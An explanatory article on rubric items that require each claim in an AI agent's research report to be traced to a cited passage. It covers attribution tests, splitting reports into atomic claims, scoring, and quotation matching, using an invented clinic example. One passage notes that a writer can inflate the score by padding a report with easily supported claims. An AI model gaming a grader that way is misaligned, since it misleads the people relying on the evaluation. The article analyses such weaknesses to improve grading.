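# Rubric items that require every claim to be traceable to a source

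## What it means to tie a claim to a source

A rubric is a list of criteria, called rubric items, for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics for essays, and researchers now use them for reports by AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that search the web over many steps and write up what they find. The grader, either a person or another language model (a judge model), records whether the report satisfies each item. Some items are evidence-linked, meaning they give credit only if the report ties a claim to a passage or dataset that the grader can open and check.

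A question with one short answer needs no rubric. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a material with a certain band gap and dislocation density, whose only right answer is gallium nitride. A request to compare two medical treatments or plan a business has many acceptable answers, and agents answer such requests at length. The reports collected from Google's Gemini for the paper averaged about 7,500 words. The benchmark therefore pairs 101 open-ended requests with 2,593 rubric items, 20 to 43 per request, all written by people.

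One of Sharma and colleagues' six categories of rubric item covers the use of references, which should be specific, relevant and supportive of the claims. Yet their published judge prompt contains only the report and the criterion, with an instruction to rely on nothing outside the document. Without the cited pages, a judge model can check that a citation stands next to a claim and that the source has a respectable name, but not whether the source supports the claim. An item worded "cites reliable sources" is weaker still, because a report can satisfy it by listing good journals at the end without linking any of them to a particular sentence.

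A single mark for the whole report has a similar defect. In *ViDR* (2026), a judge model rates the "verifiability" of reports that combine text and figures from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, so a reader cannot tell which claim lowered the mark. *CompareDR* (2026) is more cautious. Its instructions warn the judge that web addresses in a report "are not proof of factual support". They let the judge request one narrow check per item, tied to an exact passage of the report, and add that such a check does not certify the rest.

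Citations often lead to relevant pages that don't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models write reports with citations, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. Among the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the claim. For GPT-5.4, every link worked, but only 48% of citations supported the claim. The support test fails a citation if the source contradicts the claim, doesn't address it, or is uncertain about it. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. Even so, a rubric item that checked only links and topics would have passed most of the citations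 that failed the support test.

Readers seldom catch what such an item misses. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed 303 people short chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers drew the citations at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than valid ones did. Of 1,976 answers with at least one citation, participants checked a citation in 193. A grader who gives credit just because citations are present makes the same mistake as these readers.

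### The parts of an evidence-linked item

The following example is invented. An agent's report contains this sentence:

> The clinic's 2024 triage rule cut median waiting time by 30%, from 50 to 35 minutes, without raising readmissions.

The report cites one source for the claim. According to that source, the median waiting time fell from 50 to 35 minutes after the rule began in March 2024, and the clinic hired two more physicians in the same period. Readmissions were unchanged overall but rose from 6% to 8% among patients over 75. The report quotes only the source's sentence on waiting time and its words on overall readmissions.

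An evidence-linked item has five parts. The claim is the statement being checked, such as that median waiting time fell from 50 to 35 minutes. The source is the document or dataset the report cites for the claim. The locator is the place to look in the source, such as a page, line number or table cell, and the passage is what appears there. The verdict is the grader's judgement of whether the passage supports the claim.

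*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for veterinary questions that includes all five. The researchers instructed language models to follow each claim with one or more excerpts from a research article, and each excerpt with the article's identifier and line numbers. The excerpts averaged 128 characters, roughly one sentence. A judge model then compared each claim with its excerpts and returned a yes or a no with a short explanation. A veterinarian who doubts a dosage can use the line numbers to check it in the article.

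Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, write the same structure in symbols. A text splits into units u₁, …, uₙ, usually sentences, and each unit uᵢ has a set Qᵢ of word-for-word quotations from known sources. The set is empty if the unit needs no citation. In their example, two quotations support the claim that Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km, one for the moon's rank by size and another for the diameter. A verdict on one claim can therefore involve several passages. The relation between a unit and its quotations also varies in strength. A paraphrase conveys the same information as its quotations (Qᵢ ⇔ uᵢ). An entailed sentence conveys no more than its quotations do (Qᵢ ⇒ uᵢ), so the writer may not add information. Most systems for writing with citations aim at entailment, which by itself sets no limit on what the writer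 leaves out.

Citations vary widely in how precisely they locate the evidence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 43% worked with citations to whole documents, 40% with citations to paragraphs, and only 12% with citations to sentences. When a citation points to a whole document, the checker has to search it, and a failure to find support is open to dispute because the checker may have skimmed the page with the supporting sentence.

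A source can also be on the right topic but contradict the claim, so graders do well to record relevance and support separately. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a false claim, cited to an open calculus textbook, that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so the citation is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

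### The "According to" test

The meaning of "supports" here comes largely from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, a 2021 Google Research paper by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues. Let P be the parts of a body of sources that a system offers as evidence, and s a sentence that makes sense on its own once the reader knows the time t at which to interpret it. The pair (s, t) is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

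The sentence "He was 25 years old" fails the requirement that s make sense on its own, because nobody can test a claim about an unnamed person. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released" meets the requirement. Rashkin and colleagues pair it with a paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age at the time, but a hearer can calculate it from the dates and will affirm the statement. Similarly, the 30% in the clinic example passes although it doesn't appear in the source, because a hearer can calculate it as (50 − 35) / 50 = 0.30.

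The "generic hearer" is an idealisation, and real people judge differently. In the study's trials, trained annotators accepted a passage about "mayer" as evidence for a statement about the musician John Mayer. Two of the paper's authors, rating as experts, did not, because the difference in naming left some doubt that "mayer" was the musician.

For the clinic, the result depends on how much of the source counts as P. If P is only the two quoted fragments, a hearer will affirm that the median fell from 50 to 35 minutes and that readmissions did not rise overall. A strict hearer would not affirm the verb "cut", because the fragment reports a fall after the rule began but doesn't say the rule caused it. If P is the whole source, the hearer also sees the two new physicians and the rise among patients over 75. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to fail any output that misrepresents the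 source because it is misleadingly worded or "missing important context", so the clinic sentence should fail under that instruction.

In most of their experiments, P was a whole document, a longer passage or a table, so annotators could notice missing context. A grader who sees only a quoted line cannot do the same. A precise locator such as a line number makes the check quick, but it also narrows what the checker is likely to read. Worledge and colleagues keep the quotation short but interpret it in the context of its original source, which preserves the wider reading only if the grader opens the source.

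The test does not establish whether the source is right, even when the whole source is in view. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to other measures. Kartáč and colleagues asked their veterinary annotators to judge whether the excerpts supported a claim, regardless of whether it was correct, so the answer is "no" for a true claim without support and "yes" for a false claim that matches its excerpt. The figure of 35 minutes passes even if the clinic measured its waiting times badly. Worledge and colleagues assume, "within reason", that pages found through Google are trustworthy and current. They explain that judging reliability may take expert knowledge and a careful comparison of several sources.

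The test also doesn't show whether the source is representative, because it concerns only P. If five other clinics had tried the same rule and seen no change, the verdict on this sentence would be the same.

Some of the study's scores show how much attribution differs from overall quality. On 200 news articles, a program that builds summaries by copying sentences from the article passed in 99.4% of the cases that annotators could interpret. The reference summaries, taken from highlights that journalists had written for the same articles, passed in 54.1%. The annotators judged only whether the article contained everything in the summary, so a summary could fail without being wrong, and copying was the safest way to pass.

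### Who supplies the evidence

Some evidence-linked items, including some in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judge models that can use tools, require the report to supply the evidence. The judge must follow the report's links and footnotes, open the pages in a browser and check every relevant claim against them. If those references are insufficient, the judge may search for a missing fact, but if the item requires a link, the judge may not search for one the report omitted. A claim that the judge still cannot verify scores 0.

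In other items, the rubric's author finds the evidence beforehand and attaches it. Items in *FinFIRST* (2026), which tests searches for financial information, can specify the expected figure and its definition, period and source. A report fails the item if its figure comes from the wrong year, or if it gives the right conclusion but omits a required source. *DRBench Pro* (2026) turns links in a knowledge graph into items hidden from the agent. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) lays out a graph of evidence, intermediate claims and a conclusion. The judge records which pieces of evidence the report cites, and grades the conclusion only if the report supports all the claims that lead to it.

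The clinic's report may well pass an item that requires a quoted passage for every statement about waiting times and readmissions, because it has a genuine quotation for each. But it fails if the item's author has read the whole source and requires the report to mention that readmissions among patients over 75 rose from 6% to 8%, with the relevant sentence attached for the grader, because the report leaves that rise out. Evidence attached to the item can expose an omission, which is very hard to do with evidence that the report's writer selected.

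Attaching sources to the items also has drawbacks. The rubric's author must know the subject before any agent writes about it, and the items can cover only what the author has read. A report that finds a newer or better source than the attached one may lose the mark. Items that let the report supply the evidence work for any topic and any claim, including claims the author didn't foresee. The two kinds of item therefore complement each other, and some rubrics contain both. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such benchmark, ResearchQA, which has 21,400 questions and about 7.5 items per question. Its rubrics combine facts from published survey articles, criteria from a model's own knowledge, and checks on the citations.

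### Which claims need a source

Facts and figures need a source, and so do views that the report attributes to someone. The source for a view must show that the person or organization holds it. For example, "The clinic credits the triage rule with the shorter waits" would need a passage in which the clinic gives the rule that credit, and the invented source has no such passage.

Evaluation methods differ in how they score text without citations. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge model first determines whether the text needs a citation. An uncited factual statement scores 0 for support, while a transition, summary or step of reasoning scores 1. Kartáč and colleagues give 0 to every claim in a stretch of text without citations. They argue against filtering claims because uninformative or subjective ones are rare in veterinary answers, and a filter might discard a claim that matters to a patient.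 In a general report, their rule would also penalise transitions, such as a sentence announcing that the discussion now turns to costs.

Worledge and colleagues expect a citation for every sentence with a factual claim, though they grant that the right practice depends on what is common knowledge and on what users in a given field need. What counts as common knowledge is a matter of judgement. For example, a patient might need a source for the definition of a readmission, but a hospital manager does not.

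A report's own inferences need no separate source if they follow from claims that have one. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of language models, includes a procedure for checking this. When the sources cited in a paragraph neither support nor contradict a claim, a judge model compares it with the list of claims already verified. If one of them entails the claim, it counts as supported, so the report doesn't need a citation after every sentence.

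The entailment has to hold, however. Suppose the clinic report went on, without a citation, "The rule therefore works." Under the procedure in *DEEPRUBRIC*, a judge could class this as reasoning and give it full credit. Under the procedure in *Thomson*, it should fail, because a fall in waiting time after the rule began does not entail that the rule caused the fall. The second result is better, because causal conclusions often look like reasoning but are among the claims that most need evidence.

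*CompareDR* exempts recommendations from outside checks, along with assumptions that the report openly marks as hypothetical. No passage could confirm advice such as "The clinic should keep the rule" in the way that a passage confirms a median. But the claims that support this advice, that waits got shorter and readmissions did not change, still need sources.

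## Splitting a report into claims that can be checked

A grader who has to accept or reject the clinic sentence as a whole will reject it, because the source doesn't show that the rule caused the shorter waits. The rejection is fair, but a reader can't learn from it that the report gives the waiting times correctly. Most methods for checking long reports therefore break the text into atomic claims, each small enough to receive a single verdict. A language model usually selects the checkable statements, splits them into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and removes duplicates.

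### From one sentence to five claims

Selecting claims to check means leaving out transitions, advice and opinions. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, studied ways to find likely errors in long answers. They had a model split each answer into claims and then label each claim objective or subjective, and they scored only the objective ones. Splitting first preserves the factual part of a sentence that mixes fact and opinion. For example, a grader can keep the date in "The clinic's excellent triage rule began in 2024" and drop the praise.

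Splitting needs a rule about what may go missing. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, instructed a model to put every name, number, date, place and qualifier of the original into at least one claim, and to add nothing. Such an instruction could turn the clinic sentence into five claims:

1. The clinic's triage rule began in 2024.
2. The clinic's median waiting time fell from 50 to 35 minutes after the rule began.
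3. The clinic's median waiting time fell by 30% after the rule began.
4. The rule caused the fall in the clinic's median waiting time.
5. Readmissions at the clinic did not rise after the rule began.

These claims have already been rewritten to make sense on their own. Splitting alone would leave fragments such as "from 50 to 35 minutes", which the model can complete only if it sees the surrounding text. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) cut long answers into chunks of about 300 characters and gave the model each chunk with the preceding one and the user's question, so that the model could work out what a word like "it" referred to.

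Duplicates arise when a report repeats a claim, for instance in its summary, or when one claim follows from another, as claim 3 follows from claim 2 by arithmetic. A grader who removes only repeated statements keeps both claims, while one who removes everything that follows from another claim drops claim 3. Either choice is defensible, but they lead to different scores.

### Supported claims divided by all claims

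Once each claim has a verdict on whether its source supports it, the basic score is the supported share:

supported share = supported claims / all claims

Suppose that only claim 4, the causal claim, fails. The clinic sentence then scores 4/5, or 80%.

This fraction comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. Liu and colleagues describe its unit as an "atomic fact", a short sentence with one piece of information, and its score as the proportion of those facts that had support. FActScore compares each claim with a reference text that the grader supplies, such as the Wikipedia articles that Bouchard and colleagues used, so a claim can pass even if the answer cites nothing. An evidence-linked item keeps the fraction but compares each claim with the passage that the report itself cites.

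SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) added a separate step after the split to replace pronouns and vague references. A short answer with a few safe claims can score 100% on the fraction of supported claims, so SAFE also sets a target number of facts, K, and measures how far the supported facts go towards it. VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) kept the idea of a target but changed the unit to a "verifiable claim" that retains modifiers such as dates and places, and it combined splitting and rewriting in one step. With Claimify (2025), Metropolitansky and Larson assessed the quality of the split by checking whether each claim follows from the original text, whether it stands alone, and whether the claims together cover the original.

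A grader using any of these methods still has to decide how finely to split the text, and the score depends on that decision. The clinic sentence, for example, can receive at least five different scores.

| How the grader splits the clinic sentence | Supported / all | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0/1 | 0% |
| Cause and figures together in one claim | 2/3 | 67% |
| The two numerical claims merged | 3/4 | 75% |
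| Five claims, as listed above | 4/5 | 80% |
| Before and after figures separated | 5/6 | 83% |

The report, the source and the error are the same in every row. If one of n claims fails, the score is (n − 1)/n, so splitting the supported text into more claims raises the score. A rubric item that requires 80% of claims to be supported would fail the sentence in the first three rows and pass it in the last two. For the same reason, a writer can raise the score by padding a report with claims that are easy to support.

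The differences are just as large in real texts. Liu and colleagues applied three systems to the same 200 answers from GPT-4. RefChecker, which extracts subject-relation-object triples, produced 5,198 facts, and VeriScore produced 10,686. Their own system, TriQua, produced 10,032 facts, or 15,216 units if each attached condition counts separately.

Bouchard and colleagues scored biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash by claim and by sentence, and found that 72.3% of claims were correct but only 46.2% of sentences. Part of the gap arises because the claim figure leaves out subjective claims, while the sentence figure includes every sentence. Sentences also held about five claims on average, and one wrong claim can be enough to fail a sentence. If errors fell at random, only about 20% of five-claim sentences would be free of them (0.723⁵ ≈ 0.20), so the errors probably cluster in certain sentences.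 There is no fixed rate for converting one score into the other, and two reports' scores are comparable only if the same model split both reports under the same instructions.

Graders agree more often on smaller units. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o re-grade samples of 400 units that Gemini-2.5-Flash had already graded. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims, compared with 82% to 85% of sentences. The researchers think this is probably because a sentence can contain both correct and incorrect claims, so the grader has to decide how much the incorrect part matters.

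### Small claims lose context

A claim can also be too small to check. Hu, Long and Wang (2025), whose work Liu and colleagues summarise, classified the typical errors of splitting as omitted context, ambiguity, excessive splitting, and changes to the original meaning. Dey and Collomosse report that Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025) described the underlying problem as a conflict between splitting, which isolates a fact from its context, and standalone rewriting, which puts the context back. Wanner and colleagues addressed this by taking the context into account when checking the claim.

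Claim 2 shows the conflict. "The median waiting time fell from 50 to 35 minutes" is a small claim, but it doesn't name the clinic or the period, so a passage about another clinic could appear to support it. "The clinic's median waiting time fell from 50 to 35 minutes after its triage rule began in 2024" is clear, but it repeats claim 1. If the rule had actually begun in 2023, both claims would fail, and the report would lose two marks for one mistake.

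TriQua is meant to keep the context without this double penalty. It represents a fact as a base triple and attaches any conditions as qualifiers. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. The base triple is (France, has population of, 64.5 million), and the two qualifiers give the year and the exclusion. A model checks the whole fact against the evidence and marks the parts that are wrong. The triple and each qualifier count as separate units, so a fact with m qualifiers has m + 1 units. If only the year were wrong, the sentence would score 2/3 under TriQua and 0 under VeriScore, which keeps the sentence as one claim.

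Liu and colleagues also count repeated units once. For example, TriQua may extract two facts from a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo won two competitions while playing for Corinthians, each with the qualifier "played for Corinthians". That makes four units, but only three are distinct. If the club were wrong, the score would be 2/4 with the repeat and 2/3 without it.

They tested these choices on 157 ChatGPT biographies whose individual facts people had already judged. Across five language models, TriQua's score differed from the human score by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points. When each fact and its qualifiers had to pass or fail together, the error grew to between 9.2 and 10.1 points. Counting repeated units gave an error of 8.2 to 8.8 points. The comparison favours small units, though, because the human score was a count of atomic facts. A method that counts small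 units should come closer to that score whether or not they are the better measure.

Partial credit can also be too generous. Suppose the clinic report had claimed that readmissions did not rise among patients over 75, when according to the source they did. TriQua could treat "readmissions did not rise" as the base triple and the age group as a qualifier, mark only the qualifier as wrong, and give the claim 1/2. The report would then get half credit for a general statement about readmissions that it didn't make, which would be a bad result for a safety claim.

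Rewriting claims can also add too much. On the 200 GPT-4 answers, two judge models rated 97% to 98% of VeriScore's claims as standing alone, compared with 94% to 95% of TriQua's. But they rated only 96% to 97% of VeriScore's claims as following from the original text, compared with 98% to 99% of TriQua's. Liu and colleagues read examples and found that VeriScore sometimes added context that was not in the text. A report can lose marks for such an addition even though its writer never claimed it.

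### Testing whether the split is faithful

A bad split can hide an error as well as create one. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives an example in which a model splitting a false statement might change it to "Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949". The new claim is true, so the checker passes it, and the report gets credit for a correction that the grading software made.

Huang proposes three automatic tests of a split. All of them use a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. Completeness is the probability, according to the classifier, that the claims together cover the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that follow from the original. The third test, semantic entropy, measures how much the claims overlap. The classifier puts two claims in the same group if either follows from the other, and the entropy is

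−Σ P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Claims 2 and 3 of the clinic sentence form one group, because the percentage follows from the figures. With natural logarithms, the entropy of the five claims is 1.33, compared with 1.61 for five claims that don't overlap at all.

A split has to do well on all three tests. A model that returns the sentence unsplit does well on completeness and correctness but has an entropy of zero, while a model that invents claims can reach a high entropy. Among the models that Huang compared, Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy, but only 11% of its claims followed from the original text, compared with 95% for the larger Qwen3-32B. Huang's own classifier produced these numbers, so they depend on how well it recognises a faithful claim.

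Two of Bouchard and colleagues compared 410 claims by hand with the 15 answers from which Gemini-2.5-Flash had extracted them. They found that 409 claims (99.8%) were faithful to the answers and only three claims were missing. Thirteen claims (3.2%) were accurate but couldn't be understood without going back to the answer. At that rate, a report with 500 claims would have about 16 of these. The answers were also easy to split because they described people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, which can mostly be described in separate facts. A research report contains more comparisons and conditions, so its error rate is probably higher.

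### Splitting can make verdicts less accurate

Even a faithful split does not always help the checker. Liu and colleagues gave two Qwen models short claims with the relevant evidence, and both did best when the claims were left unsplit. The larger model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 86.2 without splitting, 85.9 with TriQua, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker. The smaller model scored about four points higher without splitting than with TriQua. Hu and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion about short claims and strong checkers.

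Much of the loss came from how the researchers combined the verdicts. They accepted a claim only if all its parts passed, so one mistaken verdict could cause a supported claim to be rejected. If a checker correctly passes 95% of supported parts and makes its mistakes independently, a fully supported claim with five parts would pass only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

Huang used the same rule and found a similar pattern. The best of seven checkers had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of 74.7% without splitting, 73.3% on claims split by GPT-4, and 72.4% on claims split by Huang's model. Three weaker checkers gained about a point or less from GPT-4's splits. Both tests provided the evidence in advance, so they could not measure whether searching for a single small fact finds a better passage. Short claims are also the easiest case for a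 checker that doesn't split, and a report of several thousand words needs more than one verdict anyway.

### Rigid splitting and the warrant gap

Dey and Collomosse examined how much of this loss comes from the form of the split. They start with a common fault in automated fact-checking, where a system reaches the right verdict but cites the wrong evidence. In one case from their data, a system correctly accepted a claim but cited a passage that supported a different date. They use the term "warrant gap" for the difference between reaching the right verdict and having evidence that justifies it.

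The Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP) is the share of a system's accepted claims whose cited text entails the claim, according to a separate classifier. On claims with evidence chosen by people, 98% of the acceptances that the classifier approved were correct, but it approved only 79% of those that deserved approval, so WSP tends to be too low. The evaluation had no comparable human evidence for claims that require several retrieved documents.

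The main experiment tested three small open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on each of four collections of claims. FEVER and SciFact contain general and scientific claims that one short passage can usually settle. The other two, 5PILS and DP, supply several retrieved documents per claim. In the baseline, the model read the claim and the evidence and gave a verdict with a quotation. In the rigid split, it divided the claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, ignoring any that didn't apply. It then searched each document for a quotation for each part and combined the results into a verdict.

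Rigid splitting lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations. The largest loss was on FEVER, where Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points, from 88.7% to 61.1%. Qwen3-4B lost 23.6 points on the same claims. Dey and Collomosse attribute the losses to slots that mean too little when the model judges them separately. For example, the "when" slot in the clinic sentence would contain only "2024", which a source could mention in connection with almost anything.

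Their repair, SIFT, checks the evidence again with the full claim in view. The model changes a rejection to an acceptance if it finds a quotation that explicitly supports the whole claim, and an acceptance to a rejection if it finds one that contradicts the claim. Otherwise, it keeps the first verdict. Across the ten combinations that lost accuracy, SIFT recovered 53.2% of the loss, but unevenly. Gemma2-9B recovered to 78.7% on FEVER, while Llama3.1-8B, which had fallen from 67.6% to 56.4% on SciFact, recovered only to 56.9%.

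Accuracy alone makes rigid splitting look worse than it is for evidence-linked items. With direct prompting, Llama3.1-8B correctly judged 67.4% of the DP claims, but its cited text entailed the claim in only 29.7% of its acceptances (the WSP). Rigid splitting reduced its accuracy to 51.4% but raised the WSP to 72.5%, and the WSP matters more for these items. But a system can also raise its WSP by accepting very few claims, so the researchers report both numbers.

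They then replaced the six slots with free atomic splitting, in which the number of claims depends on the text. Most FEVER claims stayed close to a single fact, while those in 5PILS split into about three. The worst loss shrank from 27.6 points to 7.4. Compared with direct prompting, accuracy rose in six combinations and fell in six, with almost no change on average, and WSP rose in all twelve, so the fixed slots had caused most of the losses. When the researchers added the second look to free splitting, accuracy rose in nine of the twelve combinations but WSP fell in eleven, so the second look is less clearly worthwhile there. The models were small by current standards, and the losses may be smaller with a stronger grader.

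These results favour letting the number of claims depend on the text and keeping the original sentence beside each claim. They also favour checking the whole sentence after its parts have passed, at least when the parts draw on different documents. Dey and Collomosse sort failures in the evidence for accepted claims into five categories, which the clinic example can illustrate.

| Failure | What is wrong with the evidence | Invented example |
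|---|---|---|
| Identity | It concerns another person, organisation or event | The passage describes a different clinic |
| Predicate | It has the right subject but a different property, action, quantity or time | The passage gives the mean waiting time, and the claim is about the median |
| Aggregation | Each passage covers part of the claim, but together they don't describe one event | One document dates the rule to 2024, and another reports a 15-minute fall in 2021 |
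| Undercutter | It supports the claim until the reader sees the surrounding context | The passage says readmissions were unchanged, and the next sentence reports a rise among older patients |
| Unable | It is empty, garbled or impossible to find | The quotation does not occur in the source |

Splitting a claim can cause aggregation failures, because different documents may support different parts. To catch these failures, Dey and Collomosse added a final stage that compares SIFT's verdict with a separate scan of the evidence and can overturn the verdict. On claims held back for testing, this stage raised WSP in ten of twelve combinations and accuracy in nine. It reduced aggregation failures because it can reject a bad combination, but identity and predicate failures persisted because it can't supply a passage that the first search missed. Undercutters are a separate problem, since the context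 that would reveal them may be outside the cited text. For this reason, claim 5 of the clinic sentence passes if the grader sees only the quoted words.

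## Checking that the passage exists and supports the claim

For each claim on the list, the grader has to find the cited passage and then judge whether it supports the claim. Software can do most of the finding because it only has to compare text. Judging support takes a person or a judge model. The two results are worth recording separately because a report's quotations can all be accurate while most of its claims lack full support.

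### What a usable locator contains

A locator is usable if someone who has never seen the report can follow it to the same evidence. A section number alone is not enough. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,915 legal questions and answers about Canadian federal statutes. Their instructions for the questions required the model to copy the words of the provision as evidence, not just give a section number or heading. It also helps to give both a position and a quotation. If a new edition shifts the page numbers, a reader can search for the words, and if the words occur several times, the position shows which occurrence the writer meant.

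| Source | What the locator should give | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Address, heading, quoted sentence, date of access and, if possible, a saved copy | Heading "Waiting times", sentence beginning "The median waiting time fell", read on 3 February 2025 |
| PDF | Title and edition, page, section heading and quoted sentence | Annual report 2024, second edition, printed page 14 (page 18 of the file) |
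| Table | Title, row, column, unit and any footnote to the cell | "Waiting times by year", row 2024, column "Median", in minutes |
| Dataset | Name, version, rows and columns used, and the calculation | Visit records, version 2, March to December 2024, median of the waiting-time column |

Software has trouble with PDFs because it must first extract the text from the page layout. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a research paper's contributions are new by comparing it with earlier papers. It warns that text extraction is unreliable for equations, subscripts and matrices, and the system doesn't analyse tables or figures. For *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o transcribe every table and figure in a set of clinical guidelines into plain text. A quotation from a table then only has to match the transcription,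 so if GPT-4o misread a digit, the wrong digit would pass. The grader should therefore check numbers from tables against the page itself.

A figure computed from a dataset has no passage to quote. Suppose the clinic had published its visit records, with one row per visit, and the report had worked out the median waiting time from them. The evidence would be a calculation that the grader can run again:

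```
SELECT MEDIAN(wait_minutes)
FROM visits_v2
WHERE arrival BETWEEN '2024-03-01' AND '2024-12-31'
  AND left_unseen = FALSE
```

If the query returns 35, the figure exists in the dataset much as a quotation exists in a document. Every line of the query can change the answer. Version 1 of the file might contain duplicate visits. Without the last condition, the calculation would include patients who gave up and went home, which might raise the median to 38. The column also needs a definition, since patients usually see a nurse before a physician. A report that names only the dataset leaves the grader to guess these details, and a grader who guesses differently may reject a correct figure. Checking the claim that the median fell requires running the query again for the earlier period under the same conditions.

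If a link is dead, the grader can look for an archived copy from around the date of access, or search for the title and the quoted sentence in case the page has moved. If both searches fail, the grader should record "source unavailable" rather than "no support", so that the writer knows to repair the link instead of dropping the claim. A strict item may still give no credit, as *AJ-Bench* does for claims that its judge can't verify.

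If a source is paywalled, a reader can judge whether the quoted words support the claim but can't confirm that they appear in the source or read their context. A grader with library access can do both. A free preprint is sometimes enough, but only if it contains the quotation, since figures can change before publication. An abstract is a poor substitute when the claim rests on the body of the paper.

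Graders need a dated copy of any page that has changed since the agent read it. If the clinic's page gave 35 minutes then and gives 37 today, the report's figure of 35 matches the page the agent read but is now out of date. A grader who sees only today's page will wrongly record a misquotation.

Models also find the right document more easily than the right passage. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) describe FullCite in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. It requires a document identifier and a word-for-word snippet after every claim. They gave two small open models questions with relevant documents and compared the citations with passages marked beforehand as the right evidence. On biomedical questions, with prompting alone, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 out of 100 for choosing documents and 6.2 for choosing snippets. The measure is harsh because a different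 passage that supports the claim equally well earns little or nothing. But the models also seemed to choose by position. With five documents available, 81.8% of the biomedical citations went to the first two.

### Matching a quotation with the source

Let q be the quotation and S the text of the cited section. The following procedure combines the rules of Zhang and colleagues with those of Xu and colleagues, and stops at the first match.

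1. **Exact.** Accept q if it occurs in S character for character.
2. **Normalised.** Convert q and S to a common form and search again. The clinical study puts everything in lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, reduces line breaks and repeated spaces to one space, and removes reference markers, bullets and table markup.
3. **Elided.** If q contains an ellipsis, split it there and ignore fragments shorter than ten characters. Accept q if at least two fragments remain and all of them occur in S in their original order.
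4. **Assembled.** If q joins separate pieces of S, with or without an ellipsis, accept it if every piece occurs in S.
5. Otherwise, reject q.

The assembled rule comes from *GRACE*. The model that answered the legal questions often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied and skipped those in between. A lawyer would accept such a quotation, but a plain search for the whole quotation would mark it as fabricated. Xu and colleagues also use a "partial" level for quotations with at least half their fragments in the statute, and they discarded any question with a quotation at that level or below.

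The more lenient rules matter most for weaker models. In the clinical study, 99.5% of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched exactly, compared with 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Another 23.9% of Haiku's quotations matched after normalisation, so an exact search alone would have rejected them over formatting.

String matching is also a good defence against quotations from memory. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on their legal examples and tested it with and without the text of the statute. The share of its quotations that they could not trace rose from 19.5% with the text to 83.2% without it. The answers without the statute were still fluent, so a reader would have had little warning.

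*OpenNovelty* uses a fuzzy rule, which accepts a quotation if enough of its words match. The software works with stretches of the quotation called anchors, each at least 20 characters long. An anchor counts as a hit if at least 60% of its words match the source. Let h be the share of anchors that are hits, and c the average share of matching words within the hits. Then

confidence = 0.7c + 0.3h,

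and the software halves the result if neighbouring hits lie more than 300 tokens (roughly, words) apart in the source. A quotation passes if its confidence is above 0.6.

The formula makes the threshold easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the clinic's source reads "The median waiting time fell from 50 to 35 minutes after the rule began in March 2024", and a report quotes it with 25 in place of 35. If the sentence is a single anchor, 16 of its 17 words match, so the confidence is 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 = 0.96. The misquotation passes easily, even though it gets the key figure wrong. A long quotation can pass even if one anchor in ten matches perfectly and the other nine match nothing, because the confidence is still 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73. The rule about distance, by contrast, is absolute, because half of the highest possible score is 0.5.

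When a quotation is a near miss, FullCite instead looks for the most similar passage in the cited document and, if the overlap is high enough, prints that passage in place of the model's version. The overlap is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either, and the threshold is 0.7. The misquoted clinic sentence scores 15/17, or 0.88, so FullCite would print the genuine sentence with 35 in it. A claim of 25 minutes would then appear next to a passage that contradicts it, and the support check could catch the error.

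On one set of general questions, this repair and up to three retries raised Qwen3-8B's snippet score from 12.8 to 61.9. Its document score also rose, from 33.9 to 81.0, so better wording can't explain the whole gain. For grading, the useful part of the method is the search. A grader can use fuzzy matching to find the passage in the source, but should then read the true text and note that the report misquoted it.

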